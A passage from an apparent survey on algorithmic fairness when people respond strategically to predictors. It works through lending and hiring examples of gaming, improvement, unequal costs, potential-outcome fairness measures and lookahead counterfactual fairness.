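In the lending table from the background section, 40 of group 1's 100 applicants would repay. If half of the other 60 invest in their qualifications and half of those succeed, 55 would repay. If they cheated instead, the number would still be 40.

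Raising the cut-off does not reliably discourage cheating. Xie and colleagues prove that if q + ε is at least 1, a higher cut-off always makes cheating more common. At a low cut-off, people who cheat risk losing an acceptance they would probably have got anyway, while at a very high one they have little chance of acceptance and so little to lose. If q + ε is below 1, cheating becomes more common as the cut-off rises, then less common.

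An institution that anticipates these responses gains when people improve, and loses when it accepts people who cheated or who tried to improve and failed. Xie and colleagues show that the institution can discourage cheating by changing how much weight it gives each of these effects, and that this sometimes also makes outcomes fairer. Their model assumes that every unqualified person either cheats or tries to improve, so it leaves out people who give up.

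### The decision itself, and people who stop applying

A loan can change a borrower's record even if the borrower does nothing strategic. Let D be 1 if the lender approves the loan and R be 1 if the borrower repays. If repayment adds g points to the score and default removes l points, then

X′ = X + D × [gR − l(1 − R)]

In the opening example, repayment raised Dana's score by 45 points and default would have lowered it by 70. An approved applicant with an 80% chance of repaying can expect to gain 22 points, and one with a 50% chance can expect to lose 12.5. The expected change is zero when the chance of repaying is about 61%. Refused applicants' scores don't change in this model.

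This model of response fits lending and jobs in which people build up experience. The response may change only a person's record, or it may also change the true outcome. For example, a loan may pay for a van that raises the borrower's income, and a default may leave the borrower with debts that make the next loan harder to repay.

People can also respond by not applying. Suppose someone applies only if sv ≥ k, where s is their own estimate of the chance of approval, v is the value of the loan to them and k is the cost of applying. If the loan is worth $1,000 to them and applying costs $150 in fees and lost time, they apply only if they think their chance of approval is at least 15%. If a refusal lowers their estimate from 30% to 10%, they will not apply again.

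Milli and colleagues give the example of high-achieving students from low-income families, many of whom do not apply to selective American colleges even though financial aid would often make those colleges cheaper for them. This seems to be because they have less information about college.

When people stop applying, a gap can appear to shrink although nobody has improved. Three applicants from group 1 who score 580, 600 and 620 have an average of 600. If the one with 580 gives up, the average rises to 610.

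### Unequal costs

Two groups can start out identical, face the same predictor and still diverge because changing is harder for one of them. Suppose both average 5 on a feature, and a linear predictor gives that feature a weight w of 0.6. The cost coefficient a, which is higher when change is harder, is 1.2 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. Each group moves by w/a per round, which is 0.5 for group 0 and 0.3 for group 1. After one round the averages are 5.5 and 5.3, a gap of 0.2, and after five rounds the gap is 1. If group 0 had started 1 point behind, the same responses would have closed the gap in five rounds and then put group 0 ahead.

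Hu and colleagues studied an institution that anticipates unequal costs. In their model, all responses are gaming, and the institution knows what gaming costs each group but must publish one rule for everyone. Suppose applicants in both groups are qualified if their true score is at least 50, and a loan is worth 1 to them. Adding a point to the score costs 0.04 in group 0 and 0.10 in group 1, so applicants would add up to 25 points in group 0 and 10 in group 1. A cut-off of 75 would sort group 0 perfectly, and a cut-off of 60 would do the same for group 1.

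Any cut-off between 60 and 75 produces errors that favour group 0. At 70, the lender approves unqualified members of group 0 whose true scores are between 45 and 50, and refuses qualified members of group 1 whose true scores are between 50 and 60. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, in their model, every sensible rule wrongly accepts only people with low costs and wrongly rejects only people with high costs.

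Hu and colleagues found that subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the institution. Using the same numbers, suppose the lender most wants to avoid refusing good payers, so it starts with a cut-off of 60. A subsidy then halves group 1's cost to 0.05 per point, so its members can add 20 points, and the lender raises the cut-off to 70. It still accepts every qualified applicant and now approves fewer unqualified ones. But a member of group 1 with a true score of 55 now pays 0.75 to reach the cut-off instead of 0.50, and nobody in either group gains.

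Milli and colleagues measure the burden on qualified people directly. Their "social burden" is the average cost that people who would repay must bear to be sure of approval. A lender that raises its cut-off to keep out people who game also forces some good payers to game. If good payers in both groups have the same features but changing them costs κ times as much in group 1, the difference in burden is

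burden on group 1 − burden on group 0 = (κ − 1) × burden on group 0

Suppose each group has two good payers, with scores of 600 and 640, and each point they need to gain adds 0.01 to their burden in group 0 and 0.02 in group 1. With a cut-off of 620, the average burdens are 0.1 and 0.2. Raising the cut-off to 640 doubles both, so the difference doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

A gap in burden can also arise when raising a score is equally hard for both groups, if good payers in one group start with lower scores. In the 301,536 American credit scores that Milli and colleagues studied, black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. In their simulation, the gap in burden grew with every increase in the cut-off, and it grew faster when they assumed that raising a score is harder for black borrowers. Because they had to assume how hard it is to raise a score,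 the simulation shows that the burden would be unequal but does not measure how large the gap is.

In both models, people can respond only by gaming, so their responses never change who would repay. Milli and colleagues accept that a heavier burden might be justified if it led people to improve.

### Unequal incentives and unequal information

Later work examines whether a predictor gives groups equal reasons to improve. In Efthymiou and colleagues' model, an outside body such as a regulator decides which features are desirable to improve and how to measure the difference in resulting effort between groups. The lender chooses the largest difference it will tolerate and looks for the best predictor within that limit.

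A weight of 0.6 produces efforts of 0.5 and 0.3 with the earlier cost coefficients of 1.2 and 2. A lender that tolerates a difference in effort of only 0.1 has to halve the weight, which reduces the efforts to 0.25 and 0.15. Both groups then have less reason to improve, and the predictor may be less accurate. In experiments on a census dataset, Efthymiou and colleagues found that the drawbacks of such limits were greatest when the groups differed on the features that the regulator wants people to improve.

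Effort put into one feature can also affect others, for example when paying off a debt makes it easier to pay other bills on time. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* studies how this changes the amount of effort people put into desirable features.

Shimao and colleagues (2025) proposed a related idea, strategic best-response fairness. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists it among work that judges fairness by how people behave in equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing their response. A predictor that led two otherwise identical groups to invest differently would fail such a test even if it approved both groups at the same rate.

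Groups may also respond differently because they have different information. Efthymiou and colleagues assume that people work out the scoring rule from the features and scores of others in their own group. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for on-time payments and 0.4 for a mortgage record, but nobody in group 1 has had a mortgage. Its members have no evidence about the second weight, so in the model they treat it as zero. If each feature has a cost coefficient of 1, group 0 raises its score by 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²) and group 1 by only 0.36 (0.6²).

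Lv and colleagues model people who know that a lender may be using one of several fairness rules but not which one. These people start by assuming each rule is equally likely and update their beliefs after every decision. With four candidate rules, a change that would secure approval under two of them initially has a 50% chance of working. Lv and colleagues prove that hiding the rule completely makes people put more effort into manipulation, because they don't know which rule they need to satisfy.

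### How people respond in an experiment

Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) note in *How Strategic Agents Respond* that theoretical models typically assume people are perfectly or approximately rational. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this assumption in September 2024 in an online experiment with 100 participants, using quotas to match the American population on education and gender. Participants advised a family member on preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. They saw a truthful bar chart of the system's weights and had ten hours to divide among the features.

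Ebrahimi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions, with either two or four features and either balanced or unbalanced weights. The two-feature versions had a résumé, which started at 40 points out of 100, and a cover letter, which started at 60. The four-feature versions added an interview at 60 and a LinkedIn profile at 65. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points, each of the next four added 2.5, and each further hour added 1. With two unbalanced features, for example, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter.

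| Version | Participants | Best plan | Everything on one feature | Other plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, balanced | 27 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four features, balanced | 25 | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two features, unbalanced | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four features, unbalanced | 24 | 1 | 1 | 22 |

When the weights were balanced, 35 of 52 participants found a best plan, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unbalanced. On average, participants spent 2.1 hours too few on the most important feature when there were two features and 4.1 hours too few when there were four. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, although any time there was wasted. The participants who failed to find a best plan with balanced weights all spent too much time on the résumé, which had the lowest starting score.

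These results undermine the assumption that people respond optimally once they know the rule. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that people see large weights as smaller than they are and small weights as larger. They describe this with a formula from research on how people misjudge probabilities, p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ), where a lower γ means a stronger bias. With γ = 0.5, true weights of 0.7 and 0.3 look like 0.55 and 0.45. An applicant with feature values of 40 and 60 then believes their score is 49 when it is really 46. If the cut-off is 50, they make just enough effort to gain the one point they think they need, reach a true score of 47, and are refused.

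Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes can also leave the institution worse off than it would be with rational applicants, if the bias causes a larger number of qualified people than unqualified people to fall short. *Beyond Rational Illusion* also replaces the assumption of strict rationality, in its case with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and risks.

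The experiment leaves other assumptions untested. Participants had to spend all ten hours, so the experiment cannot show whether people stop once they reach a cut-off or give up when it is out of reach. It did not compare social groups, and each version had only about 25 participants. Participants made their choice only once, whereas real applicants can learn from each other. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A lender may therefore see a weak and badly aimed response in the first round and a stronger one later, even if it never changes its predictor.

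## Checking that a fairness measure keeps its meaning after deployment

Lenders usually check a predictor's fairness on past records before deployment. The outcomes in those records depended on who got loans under the old policy. If the new predictor changes who gets loans, it also changes the outcomes. A fairness measure that depends on outcomes can therefore change even if the applicants are the same people and none of them responds to the predictor.

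### When only the approvals change

Mishler and Dalmasso isolate this effect by assuming that nothing about the applicants changes, including their potential outcomes. In their example from the background section, a loan raises a low-income applicant's chance of becoming a homeowner from 30% to about 81%. For high-income applicants, it raises the chance from 80% to 98%. High earners make up 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. At first, the lender approves 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants in both groups. The share of low-income applicants who become homeowners is

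(1 − approval rate) × 0.30 + approval rate × 0.81

which comes to about 45%. The share for high earners is 94%. A predictor that uses only income therefore predicts that high earners will become homeowners and that other applicants will not. Its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative predictions that turn out to be right, is 55% in both groups.

Loan officers who see these predictions then decide to help the disadvantaged group. They approve 90% of low-income applicants in group 1 and change nothing else. About 76% of those applicants now become homeowners, so the NPV for group 1 falls to 24%. The other figures follow from the same numbers:

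| | Group 0 | Group 1 before | Group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to become homeowners | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Approved | 70% | 60% | 84% |
| Become homeowners | 84% | 75% | 87% |
| Positive predictive value | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Negative predictive value | 55% | 55% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 14% | 27% |
| False negative rate | 11% | 24% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 78% | 66% |

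The predictor makes the same predictions about the same people, but its predictive values are no longer equal across groups, and it has become less accurate for group 1. Over the same period, group 1 went from being behind in homeownership to being slightly ahead. Someone who monitored only predictive values would see fairness getting worse and miss that the disparity in outcomes had disappeared.

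Demographic parity, by contrast, does not change for the predictor, which gives favourable predictions to 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 both before and after the change. Mishler and Dalmasso prove that these rates cannot move under their assumptions, because the rates do not involve outcomes. The proof does not cover approval rates, which did move, so a lender that wants parity in its decisions has to check them again.

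In their second example, the predictor makes a favourable prediction for 31% of applicants, based on a number unrelated to anything else about them. Its error rates are the same in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. If the lender then approved everyone in group 1 with a favourable prediction, that group's false positive rate would fall from 31% to 14%, while group 0's would stay at 31%. The predictor's accuracy for group 1 would rise from 41% to 46%, because approval would make some of its favourable predictions come true.

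Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, call such measures "self-undermining" and argue that a predictor that satisfies them in training will almost certainly violate them after deployment. This overstates the result, because if the officers had approved 90% of low-income applicants in both groups, the NPV would have fallen to 24% in both and the predictive values would still have been equal. These measures fail when outcomes shift by different amounts in the two groups, either because the lender changes its approvals more for one group or because loans help one group more.

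Their other argument is more important for long-term fairness. A measure can keep its meaning after deployment and still be no help in judging whether inequality is growing. They discuss a plan by Austria's public employment service to sort newly unemployed people by their predicted prospects and concentrate support on those in the middle. One input, an "obligation to care", lowered a person's predicted chance of finding work and could be set only for women. Women placed in the lowest category because of this input would get less support and might then stay unemployed for longer. This effect would not show up in a measure defined only on the scores. Zezulka and Genin recommend choosing a gap in real outcomes, such as the difference between women's and men's chances of finding work, and forecasting how the policy would change it.

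### Defining fairness on potential outcomes

Mishler and Dalmasso propose replacing the observed outcome with a potential outcome. A loan determines which of an applicant's two potential outcomes occurs, but it does not change either of them. In their example, 70% of low-income applicants would not become homeowners without a loan. An NPV defined on Y(0), the outcome without a loan, is therefore 70% in both groups, however many loans the lender makes. This approach also avoids the objections to changing someone's race or sex in a model, because it changes only the decision.

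Coston and colleagues show that a perfect predictor can look unfair when judged by observed outcomes. A school predicts who will fail an exam without a tutor, and everyone who gets a tutor passes. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose 40 of 100 boys would fail without help, the predictor identifies all 40, and 20 of them get a tutor. The predictor had flagged 20 of the 80 boys who pass, so its false positive rate appears to be 25% for boys and zero for girls. But those 20 boys would have failed without a tutor, so the predictor was right about them.

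Correcting this apparent unfairness can create real unfairness. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risk of a bad outcome if untreated. Treatment cut the risk by 90%, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. A predictor of untreated risk initially had a false negative rate of 50% in both groups, measured on Y(0) and calculated from its scores. They then adjusted the predictor with a standard method, which equalized error rates on observed outcomes. But the false negative rate on Y(0) rose to 58% in the group treated more often and 64% in the group treated less often, making the second group's existing disadvantage worse.

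Coston and colleagues also derive the exact conditions under which parity on observed outcomes implies parity on potential outcomes. One sufficient set requires, among other things, that people with the same untreated risk are equally likely to be treated whatever their group, and that the groups have the same risk under treatment. They consider these conditions unlikely in most applications.

*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) also uses tutoring to show how much harm using the wrong outcome can do. In its simulation, 60% of the minority students who need a tutor already have one, compared with 40% of the majority students who need one. A predictor satisfies equalized odds on observed outcomes, with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. If tutoring always works, the predictor identifies 38% of the minority students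 who need a tutor and 52% of the majority students who do. A school that followed it would take help away from the minority group, because the predictor was trained on records in which students whose tutoring succeeded look as if they never needed it.

Their solution adjusts an existing predictor by changing some of its predictions at random, with probabilities that depend on group and on the original prediction. Suppose a tool flags 80% of the students in group 1 who need a tutor and 20% of those who don't, while in group 0 it flags 60% and 10%. If 22% of the flags in group 1 are removed at random, and 6% of the unflagged students in group 0 are flagged at random, both groups end up with about 62% of the students who need a tutor flagged and about 16% of those who don't. The method finds the probabilities that minimize errors, weighted by the seriousness of each error, while keeping the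 difference in error rates between groups within a chosen tolerance. It works on commercial tools whose inner workings are secret. The drawback is that two students with identical records can receive different predictions by chance.

All of this depends on estimating outcomes that nobody observed. Besides the complete records that the background section described, Coston and colleagues' method requires that everyone had some chance of going untreated. They use a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines two models. For the outcome without a loan, each applicant contributes

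m(X) + (1 − D)/(1 − e(X)) × (Y − m(X))

Here m(X) is the estimated chance of becoming a homeowner without a loan, and e(X) is the estimated chance of approval. Suppose m(X) is 25% for low-income applicants when the true chance is 30%, and e(X) is correct at 30%. Refused applicants contribute 1.32 if they become homeowners and −0.11 if they don't, and approved applicants contribute 0.25. The average is 0.30, which equals the true chance even though m(X) is wrong. The method also works if m(X) is right and e(X) is wrong, but not if both are wrong. For repayment, the outcome of interest is Y(1), which is missing for everyone the lender refused.

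Coston and colleagues tested this approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. If staff had kept the current rate of investigation but followed a model trained on observed outcomes, they would have dismissed nearly half the cases in which officials later removed a child from home. They would have dismissed 27% if they had followed a model that predicts the risk if a report is not investigated.

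### Comparing what the decision does for each group

Li and Zou (2026), in *COPF*, use both potential outcomes and compare the average effect of a decision across groups:

effect in group g = average of Y(1) − Y(0) in group g

In the homeownership example, a loan raises the chance of owning a home by 51 percentage points for low earners and 18 for high earners. The average increase is 24 points in group 0 and 31 in group 1, a gap of 7. This gap stays the same whichever applicants the lender approves, so the lender can compare it across policies. Li and Zou call a measure with this property "deployment-stable".

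Li and Zou study systems that decide whether to show a suggested connection in a network, such as a person to follow. The system shows some suggestions at random and records each one's chance of appearing, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of showing it. When a group benefits less than average, the system raises the scores of suggestions for that group. The system could also close the gap by making suggestions equally useless to everyone, so Li and Zou add a minimum effect that each group should reach.

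The evidence that this works is limited. In a simulation with built-in bias, one version of the system reduced the average gap after a policy change from 0.0103 to 0.0076 and the worst gap from 0.0477 to 0.0274, while ranking suggestions better. The effects on real data from Wikipedia and product reviews were smaller and mixed. These datasets contained no demographic information, so Li and Zou mainly used arbitrary groups based on odd and even ID numbers. They also assumed that no connection forms unless the system suggests it, which makes Y(0) zero for everyone and removes one of the two hard-to-estimate outcomes.

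### When people change their own potential outcomes

Measures based on potential outcomes keep their meaning when decisions change, provided the potential outcomes themselves stay fixed. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a bank's higher interest rates cause more defaults. The bank may be able to correct for this effect by predicting default separately for each interest rate. This correction does not help when customers change their finances in response to the predictor, because whether they would default at a given rate can then change too.

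The lender in the background section's table satisfies equalized odds on potential outcomes, with approval rates of 75% for good payers and 25% for people who would default. Suppose 15 of the people it refused in group 1 find steadier work and become able to repay, but its scores rely on a long credit history and do not yet reflect this. Group 1 now has 55 good payers instead of 40, and the lender still approves only 30 of them, or 55%. The lender no longer satisfies equalized odds, although it has changed nothing and group 1 is better off.

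The result depends on how quickly scores reflect changes in qualifications. If the new good payers scored like the existing ones, the lender would approve 75% of all good payers in group 1, and equalized odds would still hold. If instead nine people in group 1 who would default gamed their scores to get approved, without becoming more likely to repay, the group's false positive rate would rise from 25% to 40%.

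### How equal base rates remove the conflict between measures

Improvement can also remove the conflict that Chouldechova found between equal error rates and equal predictive values when groups' base rates differ. If people respond to the predictor by becoming more qualified, the base rates can change, and the conflict goes away if they become equal. Mishler and colleagues point out that defining the measures on potential outcomes does not remove the conflict.

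Suppose 20 of the 60 people who would default in group 1 became able to repay and scored like other good payers. The lender would then approve 45 of the group's 60 good payers and 10 of the 40 people who would still default. These numbers match group 0's, so demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values would all hold.

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, ask when a decision-maker can achieve this. They model an employer whose hiring rule gives workers a reason to build skills. The employer wants both groups to have the same share of productive workers, and equal hiring rates, error rates and predictive values after workers have responded.

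An employer with only one interview score and a cut-off cannot both equalize error rates and close the skill gap if one group starts with lower skills or finds them harder to acquire. Somerstep and colleagues assume that equally productive workers get the same range of interview scores in both groups, so equal error rates require the same cut-off for both. A shared cut-off gives the disadvantaged group no extra reason to improve, so it stays behind. A different cut-off for that group might change its incentives but would make the error rates unequal.

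An employer that assesses many skills has more options, provided workers can improve some of them and not others. Suppose group 1 starts half a point behind on a skill that affects productivity, and workers improve that skill by an amount equal to its weight in the hiring rule. Weights of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 0 would close the difference. The employer could then adjust the weights on skills that nobody can change, which would alter hiring and error rates without changing anyone's incentive to improve. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, many combinations of weights achieve equality on every measure if there are enough skills.

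They describe this as achieving reform fairly, but "fairly" here means equal rates. The employer uses different weights for each group, so two workers with identical skills can have different chances of being hired. The employer must also know how workers respond, which Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In a simulation where one group had both disadvantages, their method came close to equality but did not reach it for new workers. The theory covers only where the population ends up, not how long that takes or what happens to workers in the meantime.

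### Setting different incentives for each group

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, equalize base rates by changing what a favourable decision is worth, which they call its stakes. A lender might do this by offering a larger or cheaper loan. In their model, people decide whether to become qualified before anyone scores them. Qualifying raises a person's chance of approval from the false positive rate (FPR) to the true positive rate (TPR), so they do it if the cost is no more than r × (TPR − FPR), where r is the stakes. The base rate in group g is therefore

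H_g( r_g × (TPR − FPR) )

where H_g(c) is the share of the group whose cost is at most c. A negative cost means that someone would qualify without any incentive.

Their method has two stages. The lender first equalizes the error rates by randomizing some decisions, then sets the stakes for each group so that equal shares qualify. Penn and Patty prove that this always makes equal error rates and equal predictive values compatible in their model. They give three examples in which costs follow a normal distribution. With the lending table's rates of 75% and 25%, the stakes work out as follows:

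| | Costs in group 0 | Costs in group 1 | Qualify without incentives | Stakes | Qualify afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different stakes | mean 0, SD 1 | mean 1, SD 1 | 50% and 16% | 0 and 2 | 50% of both |
| Same stakes, more people qualify | mean 0, SD 2 | mean 1, SD 1 | 50% and 16% | 4 for both | 84% of both |
| Same stakes, fewer people qualify | mean 0, SD 2 | mean −1, SD 1 | 50% and 84% | −4 for both | 16% of both |

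In the first example, qualifying is harder for everyone in group 1, so equal stakes would always leave that group behind. Stakes of 2 for group 0 and 4 for group 1 would bring both groups to 84% without making approval worthless to group 0, but the same decision would still be worth more to group 1.

In the second example, the costs in group 1 are higher on average but vary less, so a large enough incentive brings both groups to the same base rate. In the third example, the groups become equal because approval is harmful, which discourages people from qualifying. Both groups end up with a base rate of 16%, and their error rates and predictive values are also equal. A lender using only these measures could not distinguish this result from the second one.

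Penn and Patty do not say whether unequal stakes are justified, but they note that means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income already attach different consequences to the same decision. Their model assumes that people can anticipate how the predictor will classify them and can still change the behaviour it assesses, which rules out predictors based on fixed facts such as a past criminal record. It also requires people to really improve, because if they only game the predictor, the base rates stay different and the measures still conflict.

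### Which measures survive which responses

| Measure | Survives | Can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity of predictions | Any change in decisions alone | One group raises its scores more than the other, by gaming or improving |
| Equalized odds or equal predictive values on observed outcomes | Changes in decisions that shift outcomes equally in both groups | The lender approves more people in one group only, or loans help one group more |
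| Equalized odds on potential outcomes | Any change in decisions alone; improvement, if newly qualified people score like those already qualified | One group games more, or improves before its scores do |
| Equal predictive values on potential outcomes | Any change in decisions alone | One group games or improves more than the other |
| Equalized odds and equal predictive values together | Improvement that makes the base rates equal | Any response that leaves the base rates different, including gaming |
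| Counterfactual fairness | Any change in decisions alone; responses that are identical for a person and their counterfactual twin | Group membership affects how people respond, for example through unequal costs |
| Equal average effect of the decision | Any change in decisions alone; gaming that leaves potential outcomes unchanged | People change in ways that make the decision more useful to one group |

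## Working out how the counterfactual gap moves in one round

A lender with a structural causal model and a response model can calculate in four steps how one round will change a person's counterfactual gap.

1. Infer the person's unobserved factors from the evidence, and calculate the current outcome of the person and of their twin.
2. Calculate the prediction that each of them receives.
3. Apply the response model to each of them to get their new factors.
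4. Put the new factors into the outcome equation, keeping each of them in their own group, and compare the results.

A counterfactually fair (CF) predictor simplifies the second step, because both twins get the same prediction.

### Equal predictions, unequal outcomes

Zuo and colleagues' example of a gap that stays at 2 has one feature, X = U1, and the outcome Y = U2 + X + A. U1 and U2 lie between −1 and 1, and A is either −1 or 1. If a person with A = 1 has U1 = 0.5 and U2 = 0.2, their outcome is 1.7 and their twin's is −0.3. The predictor U1 + U2 gives both of them 0.7. If the groups are equally large, no CF predictor has a lower mean squared error, but its predictions are too low by 1 for everyone with A = 1 and too high by 1 for everyone with A = −1.

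Both twins respond by raising both factors by 1, so their outcomes become 3.7 and 1.7.

A lender that knows only X has to compare ranges of outcomes, because U2 could be anything from −1 to 1. Given X = 0.5, the later outcome lies between 2.5 and 4.5 if A = 1 and between 0.5 and 2.5 if A = −1. Lookahead counterfactual fairness (LCF) requires these two distributions to be identical, but their ranges share only the value 2.5.

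Choosing a different CF predictor based on U1 and U2 would not shrink the gap. If the lender used 3U1 + U2, both twins would raise U1 by 3 and U2 by 1. Their outcomes would each rise by 4 instead of 2, so the difference due to A would remain.

### How the outcome equation changes the result

With other outcome equations, a CF predictor can widen or narrow the gap. The three cases below apply the response model of Zuo and colleagues to simpler equations and are not from their paper. Each case has a single factor U and the predictor Ŷ = U, so everyone raises U by the same step in each round. The table follows a person who starts with U = 1 through two rounds with the same predictor.

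| Outcome | Values of A | Step | Outcome of the twin behind | Outcome of the twin ahead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: Y = U + A | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 2 | 2, 2.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Multiplicative: Y = A × U | 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| Logarithmic: Y = log(U + A) | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0, 0.69, 1.10 | 0.69, 1.10, 1.39 | 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 |

The additive equation fits a fixed penalty, such as prejudice that costs every business owner in one group the same amount each year. The multiplicative equation fits a labour market that pays one group twice as much as the other per unit of skill. If everyone gains the same amount of skill in that market, the pay gap widens.

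In the logarithmic case, belonging to group 1 gives a head start of one unit, which matters less as U grows. The gap is log(1 + 1/U), which never reaches zero but falls below 0.1 after nine rounds. Of the three cases, only this one satisfies relaxed LCF, and none satisfies LCF.

The general rule follows from comparing what each twin gains. If f(U, A) is the outcome and both twins raise U by s, then

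change in gap = [f(U + s, ahead) − f(U, ahead)] − [f(U + s, behind) − f(U, behind)]

where "ahead" and "behind" stand for the groups of the twin with the better and the worse outcome. The gap widens if the same improvement is worth more to the twin who is ahead. It narrows if the improvement is worth more to the twin who is behind, unless that twin overtakes the other by more than the original gap.

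Whether the gap grows also depends on the unit of measurement. In the multiplicative case, the gap widens in dollars but stays at 0.69 in the logarithm of earnings, because the twin who is ahead always earns exactly twice as much. Relaxed LCF is therefore meaningful only for a stated unit. LCF does not depend on this choice, because outcomes with the same distribution in dollars also have the same distribution in logarithms.

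Zuo and colleagues' experiments match the additive case. They simulated 1,000 people with ten features, and group membership changed the outcome by a constant 1.296. After people responded, the average gap was still 1.296 under both a CF predictor and a linear predictor with no fairness constraint. CF raised the mean squared error from 0.036 to 0.520.

The same pattern appeared in the law-school data, with sex as the group attribute and students assumed to change only their knowledge. The average gap in first-year grades was 0.026 under both predictors, on a scale from −4 to 4. The experiment used real student records but simulated how the students responded.

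In Zuo and colleagues' multiplicative simulation, the average gap after the response was 17.5 under the unconstrained predictor and 11.2 under the CF predictor, which they report as a 36% improvement. That figure compares the two predictors with each other. The published parameters imply a starting gap of about 2.2, so the CF predictor made the gap about five times as large. The unconstrained predictor widened it even more because it gave the twin who was already ahead twice as much reason to change.

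Zuo and colleagues also simulated an outcome with diminishing returns. The gap was 0.93 under the CF predictor, 14% lower than the 1.08 under the unconstrained one. They do not say which numerical values the groups have in this simulation, so we cannot calculate the starting gap or tell whether CF narrowed it.

### When a CF predictor must violate LCF

Zuo and colleagues prove that CF predictors violate LCF when responses have the form U′ = r(U, Ŷ) and the twins' current outcomes have different distributions. In the following proof, P(u) is the probability that U = u given the evidence.

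1. The chance that the current outcome equals y in group a is the sum of P(u) over every u for which f(u, a) = y. By assumption, these sums differ between the groups for some y.
2. Twins have the same U and, under CF, the same prediction, so both move to r(u, ŷ).
3. The chance that the later outcome equals y is therefore the sum of P(u) over every u for which f(r(u, ŷ), a) = y.
4. These sums also differ between the groups, so the predictor violates LCF.

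The last step does not follow if the outcome has a ceiling, like the credit score capped at 850. Suppose Y = min(1, U + 0.5A), where A is 0 or 1 and U lies between 0 and 0.5. A person with U = 0.3 has an outcome of 0.3 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1, and the gap is also 0.5 for everyone else. The predictor Ŷ = U satisfies CF. With a step size of 1, everyone's U rises to at least 1, so both twins end with an outcome of 1. All the theorem's assumptions hold, and so does LCF.

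A smaller step would not achieve this. With a step of 0.25, the same person would reach 0.55 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, a gap of 0.45. Anyone who started with U below 0.25 would still have a gap of 0.5.

The theorem therefore also requires that the outcome distributions still differ between the groups at the values of U that people reach. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but a simpler condition is sufficient, namely that the same group has the higher outcome at every value of U that people can reach. The additive and logarithmic equations meet this simpler condition, as does the multiplicative one when U is positive, but the capped equation does not.

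Many outcomes have ceilings, such as the top mark in an exam or full repayment of a loan. When both groups reach the ceiling, the measured gap closes, but the groups may still differ in ways the outcome does not measure. For example, two borrowers may both repay in full, but one may have much less money left afterwards.

The proof also assumes that twins with the same U receive exactly the same prediction. This is stricter than CF, but any predictor that uses only U satisfies it.

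The theorem doesn't cover responses that depend on group membership, for example when one group finds it harder to change. If the twin who is behind finds it easier to change, the gap can close under a CF predictor.

### When equal decisions can equalize outcomes

The gradient model assumes that people respond to a continuous score. For a yes-or-no decision, we can instead compare the twins' outcomes with and without the loan. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) shows when a decision-maker can treat twins identically and still give them equal expected outcomes. For every person, one twin must be better off than the other if both get the loan and worse off if neither does, or the two must be equally well off in at least one of these cases.

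Suppose Dana's later credit score would be 700 with a loan and 640 without one, while her twin's would be 680 and 650. If the lender approves each with probability one third, both have an expected score of 660. No other shared probability gives them equal expected scores.

Now suppose the twin would score 680 if approved and 630 if refused, so Dana is ahead either way. Equal treatment can no longer give them equal expected scores. The lender could refuse Dana and approve her twin with 20% probability, which would give both an expected score of 640. Or it could approve the twin for certain and Dana with two-thirds probability, which would give both 680. Treating twins unequally also lets a predictor satisfy LCF in the additive case, by giving the twin who is behind more reason to improve.

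### A model in which gains are proportional

In lending, the next round also depends on whether the borrower repays. Twins who receive the same decision can therefore move in different directions. Tang and colleagues include both influences in their model of tiers, the hidden socio-economic status that also equals a person's chance of repaying. A person's new tier is

H′ = min{1, H × [1 + α_D(2D − 1) + α_Y(2Y − 1)]}

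D is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if they would default. The parameters α_D and α_Y set how strongly the decision and repayment affect the tier, and both are at least 0 and less than 0.5.

If both parameters are 0.1, approving someone who repays raises their tier by 20%, and refusing someone who would have defaulted lowers it by 20%. The effects cancel out when the lender approves someone who defaults or refuses someone who would have repaid. Y also counts for people the lender refused, so in this model being able to repay helps them even though they never received a loan.

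The table shows every result for twins with tiers of 0.4 and 0.6 who receive the same decision.

| Decision for both | Who would repay | Lower twin | Higher twin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Both | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Approved | Higher twin only | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Approved | Lower twin only | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Approved | Neither | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Refused | Both | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
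| Refused | Higher twin only | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
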